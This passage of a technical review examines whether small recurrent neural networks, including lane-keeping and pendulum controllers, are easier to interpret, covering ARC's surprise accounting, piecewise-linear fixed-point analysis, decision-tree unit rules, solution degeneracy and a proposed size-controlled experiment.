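| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Incomplete |

**What counts as an explanation.** ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights instead of measured on examples. Knowing only that the network chooses among ten positions is enough for a crude estimate of 10%. ARC judges better estimates in two ways.

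One approach is to compare an estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. This is a demanding baseline because sampling takes little computation. Running the 432-parameter network on one sequence takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, and 1,000 random sequences give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

The other is surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much remains unexplained. Every check on the weights that could have turned out differently adds to the total, by one bit for the sign of a weight and by more for an unlikely coincidence. Any gap between the estimate and the true accuracy also adds to it. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For example, a training process that picks out one network in a million supplies about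 20 bits. This rule prevents an analyst from presenting a long list of individual facts about the weights as an explanation.

**The 10-parameter network.** With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The following weights, chosen by hand, solve the task perfectly:

1. After the first number x₁, unit a holds ReLU(x₁) and unit b holds ReLU(−x₁), so a − b = x₁.
2. After the second number x₂, unit a holds ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and unit b holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
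3. The readout uses a as the score for position 1 and b as the score for position 2.

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units end at 2 and 0, and the network correctly chooses position 1.

The trained network only approximates such a solution. The difference between its two scores is a piecewise-linear function of x₁ and x₂ whose pieces are wedges that meet at the origin. ARC's researchers found six wedges. In four, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the line x₁ = x₂, where the network has to switch from one answer to the other. In these two wedges, the score difference is almost exactly proportional to x₁ − x₂.

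The researchers count 14 bits of surprise for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparing coefficients in the four safe wedges, and about 22 bits for the near-equality of coefficients in the two critical wedges. Those 22 bits amount to 11 per wedge, meaning the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,000. A mismatch of that size tilts the boundary by about 1/4,000 of a radian on each side of the origin. The two slivers between the boundary and the diagonal together make up about 1/13,000 of the full circle, which matches the measured error rate.

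The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied that much optimisation, because training had to make the critical coefficients almost equal. The estimate also needs only a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

For the 32-parameter network, checking every linear piece would already be too laborious to count as a good explanation, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with sequence length. ARC's researchers therefore used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat several pieces at once. Their estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling, but they are less sure that they fully understand the network. The analysis still let them build an improved version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

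**The 432-parameter network.** With 16 units and ten numbers, the researchers looked for features that individual units compute. One identity turned out to be useful:

ReLU(m − x) = max(m, x) − x

A single unit can keep track of the largest number so far, offset by the latest input. Units 2 and 4 form a small circuit of this kind that receives no strong connections from other units. Units 6 and 7 build on it, and unit 1 builds on all four. Some of these units compute a "leave-one-out maximum", the largest of the numbers when one position is ignored, which is useful because ignoring the position of the largest number leaves the second-largest as the maximum.

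The researchers then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 units and reaches 99% accuracy. The trained network has only 16 units and works differently, in ways they could not determine. Most of its other 11 units have dense connections, and the approximations become less accurate as the units become more complex. The researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. ARC would regard even matching random sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

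Several readers of ARC's post tried to extend its analysis. One described units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. The formula fits the units' activity with an R² of 0.992, falling to about 0.95 on some subsets. It leaves out most of the other units and doesn't explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

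When another reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the smaller inputs seem to cause the network's errors. Ablating almost any unit reduced accuracy sharply, which meant that no group of units could safely be left out of the analysis.

Further work in this line showed that after the large numbers arrive, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the readout converts its angle into a position. The network distinguishes the largest number from the second-largest with a correction about a quarter as large as this main movement, in nearly the same low-dimensional part of hidden space. An analyst who looked only at the main movement would see how the network represents positions but could miss how it chooses between the two numbers.

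A reply in the same discussion asked for these relations to be derived from the weights, as ARC's standard requires, rather than observed. The reader was working on this by tracking which ReLU units are active at each step. The set of active units is fairly stable after a large input, and while it is known, the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications.

ARC's standard is stricter than most practical uses require. An engineer who wants a warning before a robot falls doesn't need to derive the robot's failure rate from the controller's weights. Meeting the standard also might not help a person understand the network, since an algorithm could produce the estimate without a readable explanation. ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. The estimate also holds only for a given distribution of inputs, in this case a standard normal.

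The equivalent for a lane-keeping controller would be to use its weights and a mathematical description of the road and the car to derive how often the car leaves the road. Even not counting its image filters, the controller in the 2020 study has about two and a half times as many parameters as the network that ARC could not explain.

### Networks with few nonlinear units

The AlgZoo networks are piecewise linear, so each step is a linear calculation as long as the same units are active. The difficulty is that sixteen ReLU units can be on or off in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations at each step. Almost-linear recurrent networks reduce this number by applying ReLU to only P of the hidden units and leaving the rest linear. The state space then divides into at most 2^P regions, so a network with 100 hidden units and P = 2 has at most four.

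Within a region, the update has the form z(t+1) = F·z(t) + b, where the matrix F depends on the region and b is a constant. A fixed point must satisfy z = F·z + b, which gives

z* = (I − F)⁻¹ · b

where I is the identity matrix. If the result lies inside the region, it is a true fixed point, and otherwise the analyst discards it. By contrast, the usual numerical search can miss fixed points that lie far from its starting states.

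For example, take a single unit with the update

z(t+1) = 0.5·z(t) + ReLU(z(t)) − 1

For negative z, the slope is 0.5 and the formula gives −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2, which is valid because it is negative and stable because the slope is below 1. For positive z, the slope is 1.5 and the formula gives −1/(1 − 1.5) = 2, which is valid but unstable. The unit therefore settles at −2 from any starting point below 2 and grows without limit from any point above it. If the constant is +1 instead of −1, the formula gives +2 for the negative region and −2 for the positive one. Both fall outside their regions, so the unit has no fixed point.

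To test how much nonlinearity different tasks need, Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory*, varied P, the number of nonlinear units. P hardly affected accuracy when the network had to judge whether a film review was positive. The network added up evidence along a single direction, with one eigenvalue near 1 and all others much smaller. That direction coincided almost perfectly with the first principal component, which explained 98% of the variance and separated positive from negative reviews. The eigenvalues explain why, in this network, the direction of greatest variance is also the direction of the slow dynamics and the one that determines the output.

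The result is different for the copy task, in which the network sees eight symbols, waits 200 steps, and then has to repeat them. A single nonlinear unit was often enough for perfect recall. More nonlinear units made performance worse, and fully nonlinear networks did worst. In one network that solved the task, the nonlinear unit was negative while the network stored the sequence and switched to positive when the network had to reproduce it.

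The nonlinear unit's role is easy to see in a plot, but it only acts as a switch. The linear units store the symbols in a complicated pattern spread across many principal components. A network with one nonlinear unit can therefore have a high-dimensional state, though its dynamics can still be calculated exactly.

An intermediate number of nonlinear units worked best for recognising handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels. With 50 nonlinear units, the network nearly always ended with almost the same pattern of active units for images of the same digit, so each digit had its own small group of linear regions. None of these tasks is a control task in which the output changes the next input.

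**The smallest network that can do a task.** Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, derived a lower bound on how simple such a network can be. Except in degenerate cases, each linear region contains at most one fixed point. A network that has to reproduce Q fixed points therefore needs at least Q regions, and

P ≥ log₂ Q, rounded up

nonlinear units. A network that stores three independent bits needs at least eight stable states, and hence at least eight regions and three nonlinear units.

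The lower bound on the number of nonlinear units in a piecewise-linear copy depends on which fixed points the copy must reproduce. When the weakly coupled two-neuron circuit stores two bits, it has four stable states, and reproducing only these takes at least two nonlinear units. The circuit also has five unstable fixed points, which separate the stable ones, and reproducing all nine takes at least four nonlinear units.

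Having enough units doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution. Tamura and Tanaka report that training a minimal network directly often fails, and in some settings it rarely succeeds. They therefore start with a larger network and reduce it:

1. Train a network with more nonlinear units than necessary, for example ten.
2. Record which linear regions it visits and which of them contain a fixed point.
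3. Choose a ReLU unit to make linear, which merges the regions on either side of its boundary. Reject the choice if it would merge two regions that contain different fixed points.
4. Repeat until no further unit can become linear without breaking this rule.
5. Retrain the reduced network from the original weights, changing the chosen units from ReLU to linear gradually.

One test system has five fixed points, so the researchers looked for reduced networks with exactly five regions and three nonlinear units, the smallest numbers the bounds allow. Across their tasks, this procedure found minimal networks much more often than direct training did. A small network that fails after direct training may therefore still have enough units for the task, and a larger trained network can contain a simpler mechanism than its size suggests.

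**Analysing a trained controller.** Emonds and Koppe (2026), in *Learning Transferable Policies from Action-free Time Series Through Dynamical Embeddings*, brought a controller into the analysis. Their almost-linear recurrent network does not issue the commands. It is a model of the system under control, which the researchers fit to recordings made without any control. A separate feedforward network, which has no hidden state of its own, reads the model's state and chooses an action. The action shifts the state before the next update:

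z(t+1) = F·(z(t) + a(t)) + b

Because the model is piecewise linear, the researchers can examine how the controller's actions change the model's fixed points and their stability. In the one-unit example, the update around the unstable fixed point at 2 is 1.5·(z + a) − 1. A constant action of 0.4 moves the fixed point to 0.8 but leaves it unstable, because the slope is still 1.5. An action that opposes the deviation in proportion to its size, a = −0.5·(z − 2), leaves the fixed point at 2 but reduces the slope to 0.75, so the state settles at 2 instead of moving away.

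Emonds and Koppe tested their controllers on a chaotic system, a double pendulum, and models fitted to recordings of neural activity and behaviour. In the neural models, the controller could change neural activity but not the behaviour the model decodes from it at that moment, so any later change in behaviour had to come through the model's dynamics. The controllers suppressed the movement the models predicted, but the researchers did not stimulate any animals. The fixed points are exact for the fitted model, but they describe the real system only as well as the model does. The results also depend on the assumption that a real intervention would shift the state as the equation describes.

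The same mathematics could apply to a recurrent controller. If both the controller and the model of its environment are piecewise linear, so is the closed loop, and an analyst can calculate its fixed points exactly. This would avoid the error in the pole-balancing example, where the controller looked stable on its own but the pole still fell. However, each additional nonlinear unit in either the controller or the environment model can double the number of regions to check.

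## Whether smaller networks have more interpretable dynamics

ARC's researchers could explain a network with two hidden units completely but not one with 16, which suggests that small networks are easier to interpret. But "easier to interpret" covers at least five claims about a small network, and some could be true while others are false:

- It has fewer units to inspect.
- Its hidden activity has fewer dimensions.
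- Each of its units has a single role.
- Training it again gives the same solution.
- A complete explanation of it is feasible.

### Fewer units to inspect

A network with fewer units gives an analyst fewer curves to look at, but it is less clear how much work this saves. Wang and colleagues assert that densely wired recurrent networks become exponentially harder to interpret as they get wider or deeper, but do not test this.

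One argument for exponential growth is that units act together. If each unit can be in one of four situations, four units have 4⁴ = 256 combinations and eight units have 4⁸ = 65,536. The argument assumes that the units vary independently and that the analyst has to consider every combination. In a lane-keeping controller, the units respond to the same road, so most combinations never occur.

The number of units also poorly predicts how long an explanation will be. Wang and colleagues described the units of six types of controller with if-then rules about the robot's state. The controllers that steered a simulated car all had a layer of eight units, but a full description took 60 rules for the GRU and 107 for the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), a relative of the liquid network that needs no numerical solver. Among the four-unit controllers that balanced a pendulum, the GRU took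 more rules than the CfC, 54 compared with 20.

### Fewer dimensions of activity

The activity of N units has at most N dimensions, so a 19-neuron controller can't use more than 19. This limit makes the small network simpler only if larger ones use more than 19 dimensions, and they often don't. The 100-unit networks that Krause and colleagues trained used fewer than ten. Wang and colleagues also examined a Decision Transformer, a large non-recurrent model that controls a running robot. Four principal components explained 67% of the variance in its 128 features, and ten explained 82%.

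The demands of the task may matter more than the number of units. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) tests this in feedforward networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Once the learner is as wide as the teacher, extra width mostly adds redundancy. That result is about weights rather than activity, but the same reasoning applies to hidden states. A limit of 19 dimensions matters only if the task needs more, in which case the small network should also perform worse.

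**Low-rank wiring.** An engineer who wants simpler dynamics can constrain the connections instead of removing units. Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, varied two properties of the recurrent weights, their rank and their sparsity. The rank is the number of independent directions along which the network can feed its past activity back to itself. Sparsity is the share of connections that are missing. The weight matrix is

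W = (W₁·W₂) ⊙ M

where W₁ has N rows and r columns, W₂ has r rows and N columns, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. M is a random pattern of ones and zeros that stays fixed during training. Without zeros in M, the rank is at most r. A 64-unit network with r = 5 has 640 trainable recurrent weights instead of 4,096.

The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and CfCs to imitate experts in two video games and a simulated running task. They then let the networks act in closed loop and ran PCA on the activity that the recurrent weights produced. Lower rank made this activity lower-dimensional, while greater sparsity made it higher-dimensional.

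Removing connections can raise the rank of a weight matrix. A three-by-three matrix of ones has rank 1, because it maps every input onto the same line. If only the three diagonal entries remain, the matrix passes on each unit's activity separately and has rank 3. Sparse wiring therefore doesn't generally lead to low-dimensional activity, and it may not explain why the first component was so large in the 2020 lane-keeping NCP. However, the NCP's wiring has layers, so the result for random patterns may not apply to it.

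Rank and sparsity had little effect on the full hidden state, which also includes the response to the current input, so ordinary PCA on the hidden state alone might miss the simplification. The type of unit made a clearer difference. The LSTMs' full activity had many more dimensions than the CfCs' at every rank and sparsity.

In Tumma and colleagues' Seaquest experiments, CfCs and LSTMs with high rank and few missing connections did best under familiar conditions. When the researchers altered the observations, CfCs with low rank and few missing connections did best. A controller can thus combine simpler recurrent dynamics with robust control without having fewer units. The researchers call their constraints interpretable because the constraints change the dynamics predictably, but they did not test whether a person could explain a low-rank controller more easily.

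### A single role for each unit

Having few units does not guarantee that each one will have a single role. A controller that has to track three variables with two units must use at least one unit for more than one variable. A larger network has room for separate roles, but training may not produce them. The ten-node controllers that Hintze and colleagues evolved had enough nodes to represent three properties of a falling block separately, but the recurrent ones still mixed them.

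The main quantitative test, by Wang and colleagues, covers a feedforward network, a GRU, an LSTM, an ODE-RNN (a recurrent network whose state also follows a learned differential equation), a CfC and an NCP.

**Fitting the decision trees.** The method has four steps:

1. Run the trained controller and record the robot's state, such as a joint angle and its speed, along with the activity of each unit.
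2. For each unit, fit a decision tree that predicts the activity from the state. The tree asks up to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the angle is below 1.4 radians, and predicts one activity for each set of answers. Each prediction has to cover at least 10% of the data.
3. Treat each path through the tree as a behaviour. One path might stand for "upright and turning clockwise".
4. Fit a second classifier that infers the path from the unit's activity alone, since the true state may be unknown when the robot is in use.

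Besides the modularity score and the mutual information gap, which is high when a single unit accounts for a behaviour, Wang and colleagues compute three scores that measure how well the rules describe the units:

- Response variance is the variance of a unit's activity within one path. It is low if the unit has a characteristic level of activity for each behaviour.
- Decision-path accuracy is the share of the conditions on the inferred path that are true of the robot's actual state.
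- Logic conflict measures how often the rules inferred from different units contradict one another. If one unit implies that a joint angle is below 3 and another implies that it is above 4, at least one inference is wrong.

The controllers learned two tasks by reinforcement learning, balancing a pendulum and making a simulated robot run, with five training runs per design. They learned to follow a lane from about 200,000 camera images, each paired with a command. The published driving results don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

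| Controller | Path accuracy, pendulum | Path accuracy, running | Path accuracy, driving | Conflict, pendulum | Conflict, running | Conflict, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GRU | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| LSTM | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| CfC | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
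| NCP | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The NCP did best on most scores. It had the highest mutual information gap in all three tasks, including 0.37 for the pendulum, where the other designs scored between 0.23 and 0.31. But the GRU had the highest path accuracy in driving, and the CfC and the feedforward network each had the fewest conflicts in one task. The feedforward network's conflict score in driving, 0.1354, is identical to its mutual information gap there, so one of the two may be a copying error.

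In the pendulum task, for every design except the NCP, at most about 30% of the inferred conditions were true. Although these controllers had only four units in the layer under study, using the trees to interpret single units was still unreliable.

The ranking also depends somewhat on the settings. When each prediction of a pendulum tree had to cover 20% of the data instead of 10%, the feedforward network had a higher mutual information gap than the NCP, 0.38 against 0.34.

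Within each task, Wang and colleagues gave every architecture the same number of units in the layer under study (four for the pendulum, ten for running and eight for driving), although the LSTM stores two values per unit, which doubles its state. The results therefore compare architectures of roughly equal size and can't show whether smaller networks are more interpretable. Comparing the four-unit pendulum controllers with the ten-unit running controllers wouldn't show this either, because the task changes along with the size.

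The Decision Transformer is the only much wider network in the study. Its mutual information gap was 0.17, within the range of 0.15 to 0.22 for the ten-unit running controllers, so its 128 features did not look unusually entangled. But it was not recurrent, and it earned a reward of about 10,000, compared with 5,823 for the NCP, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

Performance differed among the compact controllers too. In driving, the ODE-RNN completed 42% of the distance without a crash, while every other design completed at least 92%. A controller's units may be less orderly simply because it fails at the task.

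The mutual information gap may also fail to detect near-identical units, which matters when comparing network sizes because large networks often contain them. Its correction for overlapping behaviours removes all of a second unit's information about a behaviour if that is the behaviour the second unit tracks best. Two identical units can therefore score as well as a single unit with an exclusive role.

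In the NCP that drove the car, Wang and colleagues removed the eight command neurons one at a time. Without neuron 3 or neuron 7, the car still completed the whole distance, and without neuron 4 it completed 97%. Removing any of the other five reduced this to between 3% and 29%. Based on the trees, neurons 3, 4 and 7 had seemed to matter little, because two mainly followed the car's speed and the third had no clear relation to any recorded variable. This is good evidence that the trees can help find unimportant units. It also shows that even a small trained network can contain units that aren't essential to its task.

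In a test with ten people, each participant saw a camera image and the rules inferred from the units, then guessed which of two steering angles the controller had chosen. Participants were right 65% of the time with the NCP's rules and 60% with the rules of other designs. The wrong angle always pointed in the opposite direction, so a participant could often have answered from the road in the image. The test had no version with the image alone, so it can't show that the rules helped.

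In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) also held size fixed. They trained lane-keeping controllers with 19 fully connected neurons, the same number as in the 2020 NCP but without its sparse wiring. The controllers included an LSTM, a GRU, a CT-RNN, a liquid network and newer variants of the liquid network.

For each design, the researchers averaged the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the steering command over a simulated one-kilometre drive. These averages ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 in summer scenery and from 0.32 to 0.77 in winter. Activity in the liquid networks and the variants closest to them changed smoothly with the road, while activity in the LSTM, GRU and CT-RNN was more scattered. Limiting a network to 19 neurons therefore does not guarantee that its activity will closely match the road.

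Farsang and Grosu cite work from 2024 in which sparse wiring improved interpretability. They found that a densely wired network can also score well. But a network whose 19 neurons all copied the steering command would get a perfect score, so a high correlation may reflect redundancy rather than neurons with distinct roles.

### The same solution after retraining

An explanation of one trained controller is more useful if it also applies to other trained controllers. A small network has fewer weights, which might reduce the number of solutions that training can reach.

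However, even two neurons allow several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) demonstrates this in a two-neuron network and reports that training larger networks with identical settings can also produce qualitatively different solutions. Some differences are trivial, because renumbering the hidden units changes the weight matrix but not the behaviour. An analyst can find the differences that matter by matching up the units or comparing the dynamics directly.

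In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) trained 50-unit networks to switch their output on only when pulses arrived at both inputs at the same time. One network settled at a fixed point for each of the four input combinations. Another settled at a fixed point when both inputs or neither had a pulse, but its hidden units kept oscillating after a pulse at only one input, even though the output had to stay off. A correct account of one network would therefore be wrong for the other.

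The researchers found the same variety of solutions in networks with 500 units. They did not report how often each type occurred at each size, so their results can't show whether size changes the variety. The task did make a difference, since every network that had to produce an oscillating output used a limit cycle.

In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, training runs on the same task produced different internal structures, but across runs the group of units that produced the slowest rhythm was largely independent of the others.

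**Solution degeneracy** is the variety of solutions that independently trained networks find for the same task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks to measure how degeneracy depends on network size and other factors. Each condition had 50 networks with different random starting weights. The four tasks were storing several bits, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and tracking a position from speed and direction.

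Huang and colleagues compared the dynamics of two networks by fitting each with a linear rule that predicts the next hidden state from recent ones. They then found the rotation or reflection that made the two rules most similar and measured the remaining difference. Separately trained networks differed about ten times as much as two samples of activity from the same network, so the differences were not just noise.

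Widening a network usually changes how it learns. A very wide network can often solve a task with small adjustments to its random starting weights, which researchers call lazy learning. A narrower network has to reshape its activity more thoroughly. Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates with width to keep the degree of lazy learning roughly constant.

Under these conditions, the larger networks had more similar dynamics. This held on all four tasks for networks with 64, 128 and 256 units, and on the bit-storage task in a finer comparison of sizes between 32 and 512 units. The larger networks also responded more consistently to trials longer than those in training.

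With ordinary scaling, the trend was the same on three of the tasks. On the bit-storage task, the widest networks learned lazily and their dynamics became less consistent. Simply making a network wider may therefore make its dynamics either more or less consistent.

The researchers also report that the weights became more similar as the networks got larger, but this evidence is weaker. They divided the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights. By this measure, the distance between two untrained networks would also fall by about half or more from 64 to 256 units, because the number of weights grows faster than the distance.

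At a fixed network size, penalties that favoured low-rank or sparse weights also made the solutions more consistent, and harder tasks made the dynamics more consistent. However, Tumma and colleagues found that low rank and sparsity had opposite effects on the number of dimensions.

These results are evidence against the idea that small networks are more repeatable, but they do not cover networks as small as the 19-neuron NCP, and none of the tasks involved closed-loop control. Two networks can also have similar dynamics while their individual units behave differently. The comparison ignores rotations of the hidden space, so a signal carried by one unit in one network could be spread over many units in another.

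### A complete explanation

Smaller networks have fewer parameters to explain, and AlgZoo's smallest networks show that a complete explanation is sometimes possible. But a small network may have to compress its calculation in ways that are hard to understand. ARC's hand-built network for ten numbers had more units than the trained one but was easier to follow. Larger networks can also have simple mechanisms.

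Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, found an interpretable mechanism in networks with 150 units. Each plain recurrent network received random noise as input and had to produce symbols with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. Such a model is a random process that switches between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Their simplest model has two states and a 5% chance of switching between them at each step. One state nearly always emits symbol 1, and the other nearly always emits symbol 3.

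One might expect the trained network to have one attractor for each hidden state. But when the researchers switched the noise off, the activity always settled at the same fixed point. With noise, it moved around a closed orbit with two slow regions, one for each common symbol. The researchers divided the orbit into three kinds of zone according to how long the network typically took to change its most likely symbol:

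- In the slow regions, this took more than eight steps, and the noise pushed the state back and forth.
- In the "kick zones" just beyond them, it took two to eight steps, and small disturbances began to grow.
- In the transitions, it took fewer than two steps, and the state moved on almost regardless of the noise.

The researchers then looked for the units that start a transition and found six, in two groups of three, which they called kick neurons. In the slow regions, the input to a kick neuron is well below zero, so its ReLU function keeps it silent. In a kick zone, the input comes close to zero, so a little noise is enough to switch the neuron on.

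The recurrent weights show why the groups take turns. Kick neurons in the same group excite each other and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations of units accumulate the noise. Each excites its own members and one group of kick neurons, and inhibits the other population and the other kick neurons. When enough noise has built up in one population, the kick neurons it excites fire and push the network towards the other slow region.

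Torre and colleagues started the network from the same states with the same noise and changed only the units in question. The network stayed in its current slow region when they either silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise that reached the corresponding population. Doubling the activity of the kick neurons made the state overshoot the other slow region. When they changed units outside the two populations as a control, the network kept switching.

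The account therefore covers the dynamics, units and connections, and the interventions support it. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in networks trained on models with more states, where several copies of it worked together. The explanation is still incomplete by ARC's standard, because nobody has derived the symbol frequencies from the weights. The task also doesn't involve control, and its two-state structure may favour a simple mechanism. Even so, the 150-unit network shows that an analyst can trace a mechanism to individual connections in a network that isn't very small.

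### A controlled comparison of sizes

An experiment that isolates size has to change the number of units and keep everything else as similar as possible. For lane keeping, it could work as follows:

1. Choose one type of neuron and one layout, such as the liquid neurons and layers of the NCP, and build networks with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 units. Give all of them the same image filters and freeze these during training.
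2. Decide how the wiring grows. If each unit keeps the same number of connections, larger networks become sparser. If the share of possible connections stays the same, each unit receives more inputs. Running both versions separates the effect of size from that of sparsity.
3. Scale the weights and learning rates with width, as Huang and colleagues did, and check that the networks don't drift into lazy learning.
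4. Train many networks of each size from different random starting weights. Stop each one when it reaches the same closed-loop performance, for example a set number of crashes per 100 kilometres.
5. Publish the scores and the planned analysis before training the networks, and test all of them on the same roads.

Some of the smallest networks may never reach the required performance. Researchers should report how many fail, because the networks that succeed are a selected group. If only three of twenty 8-unit networks learn to drive, those three may be unusually simple.

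**Scores.** Each claim about size needs its own score, and several scores change with the number of units even if nothing of interest does.

| Claim | Possible score | Precaution when sizes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer units to inspect | Number of rules needed to predict every unit's activity to a set accuracy | Use the same accuracy at every size |
| Fewer dimensions | Participation ratio, and R² of the output predicted from the first k components | Standardise the units and also analyse random subsets of equal size |
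| A single role for each unit | Loss of performance in each driving situation when a unit is silent | Also silence the same share of units at every size |
| The same solution after retraining | Difference between the dynamics of separately trained networks | Use equal numbers of dimensions and compare with untrained networks |
| A complete explanation | Accuracy of an analyst's predictions for interventions not yet seen | Give the analyst the same amount of time for each network |

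Silencing the same share of units in each network matters because a single LSTM cell's response shrank roughly in proportion as the network grew. Joint PCA is unsuitable for this comparison because the output has more weight in a small network.

Logic conflict would also need a correction for the number of units. Suppose any two units contradict each other 2% of the time, independently of the other pairs. Four units form 6 pairs, so at least one contradiction occurs 11% of the time. Eight units form 28 pairs, which raises the figure to 43% even though each pair is as consistent as before.

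**Number of training runs.** The number of networks depends on how much the scores vary between runs. To detect a difference Δ between two sizes with a probability of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/Δ)²

networks of each size, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If the first component's share of the variance varies by 10 percentage points between runs, detecting a difference of 10 points takes 16 networks of each size, and detecting 5 points takes 63. The 2020 study appears to have analysed one network of each kind, which gives no estimate of σ.

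Running each combination of six sizes and two wiring rules 16 times gives 192 networks. This is far fewer than the 3,400 that Huang and colleagues trained, although driving networks take more computing time. Repeating the experiment with CT-RNN neurons would double the number of networks and show whether the type of neuron matters at every size.
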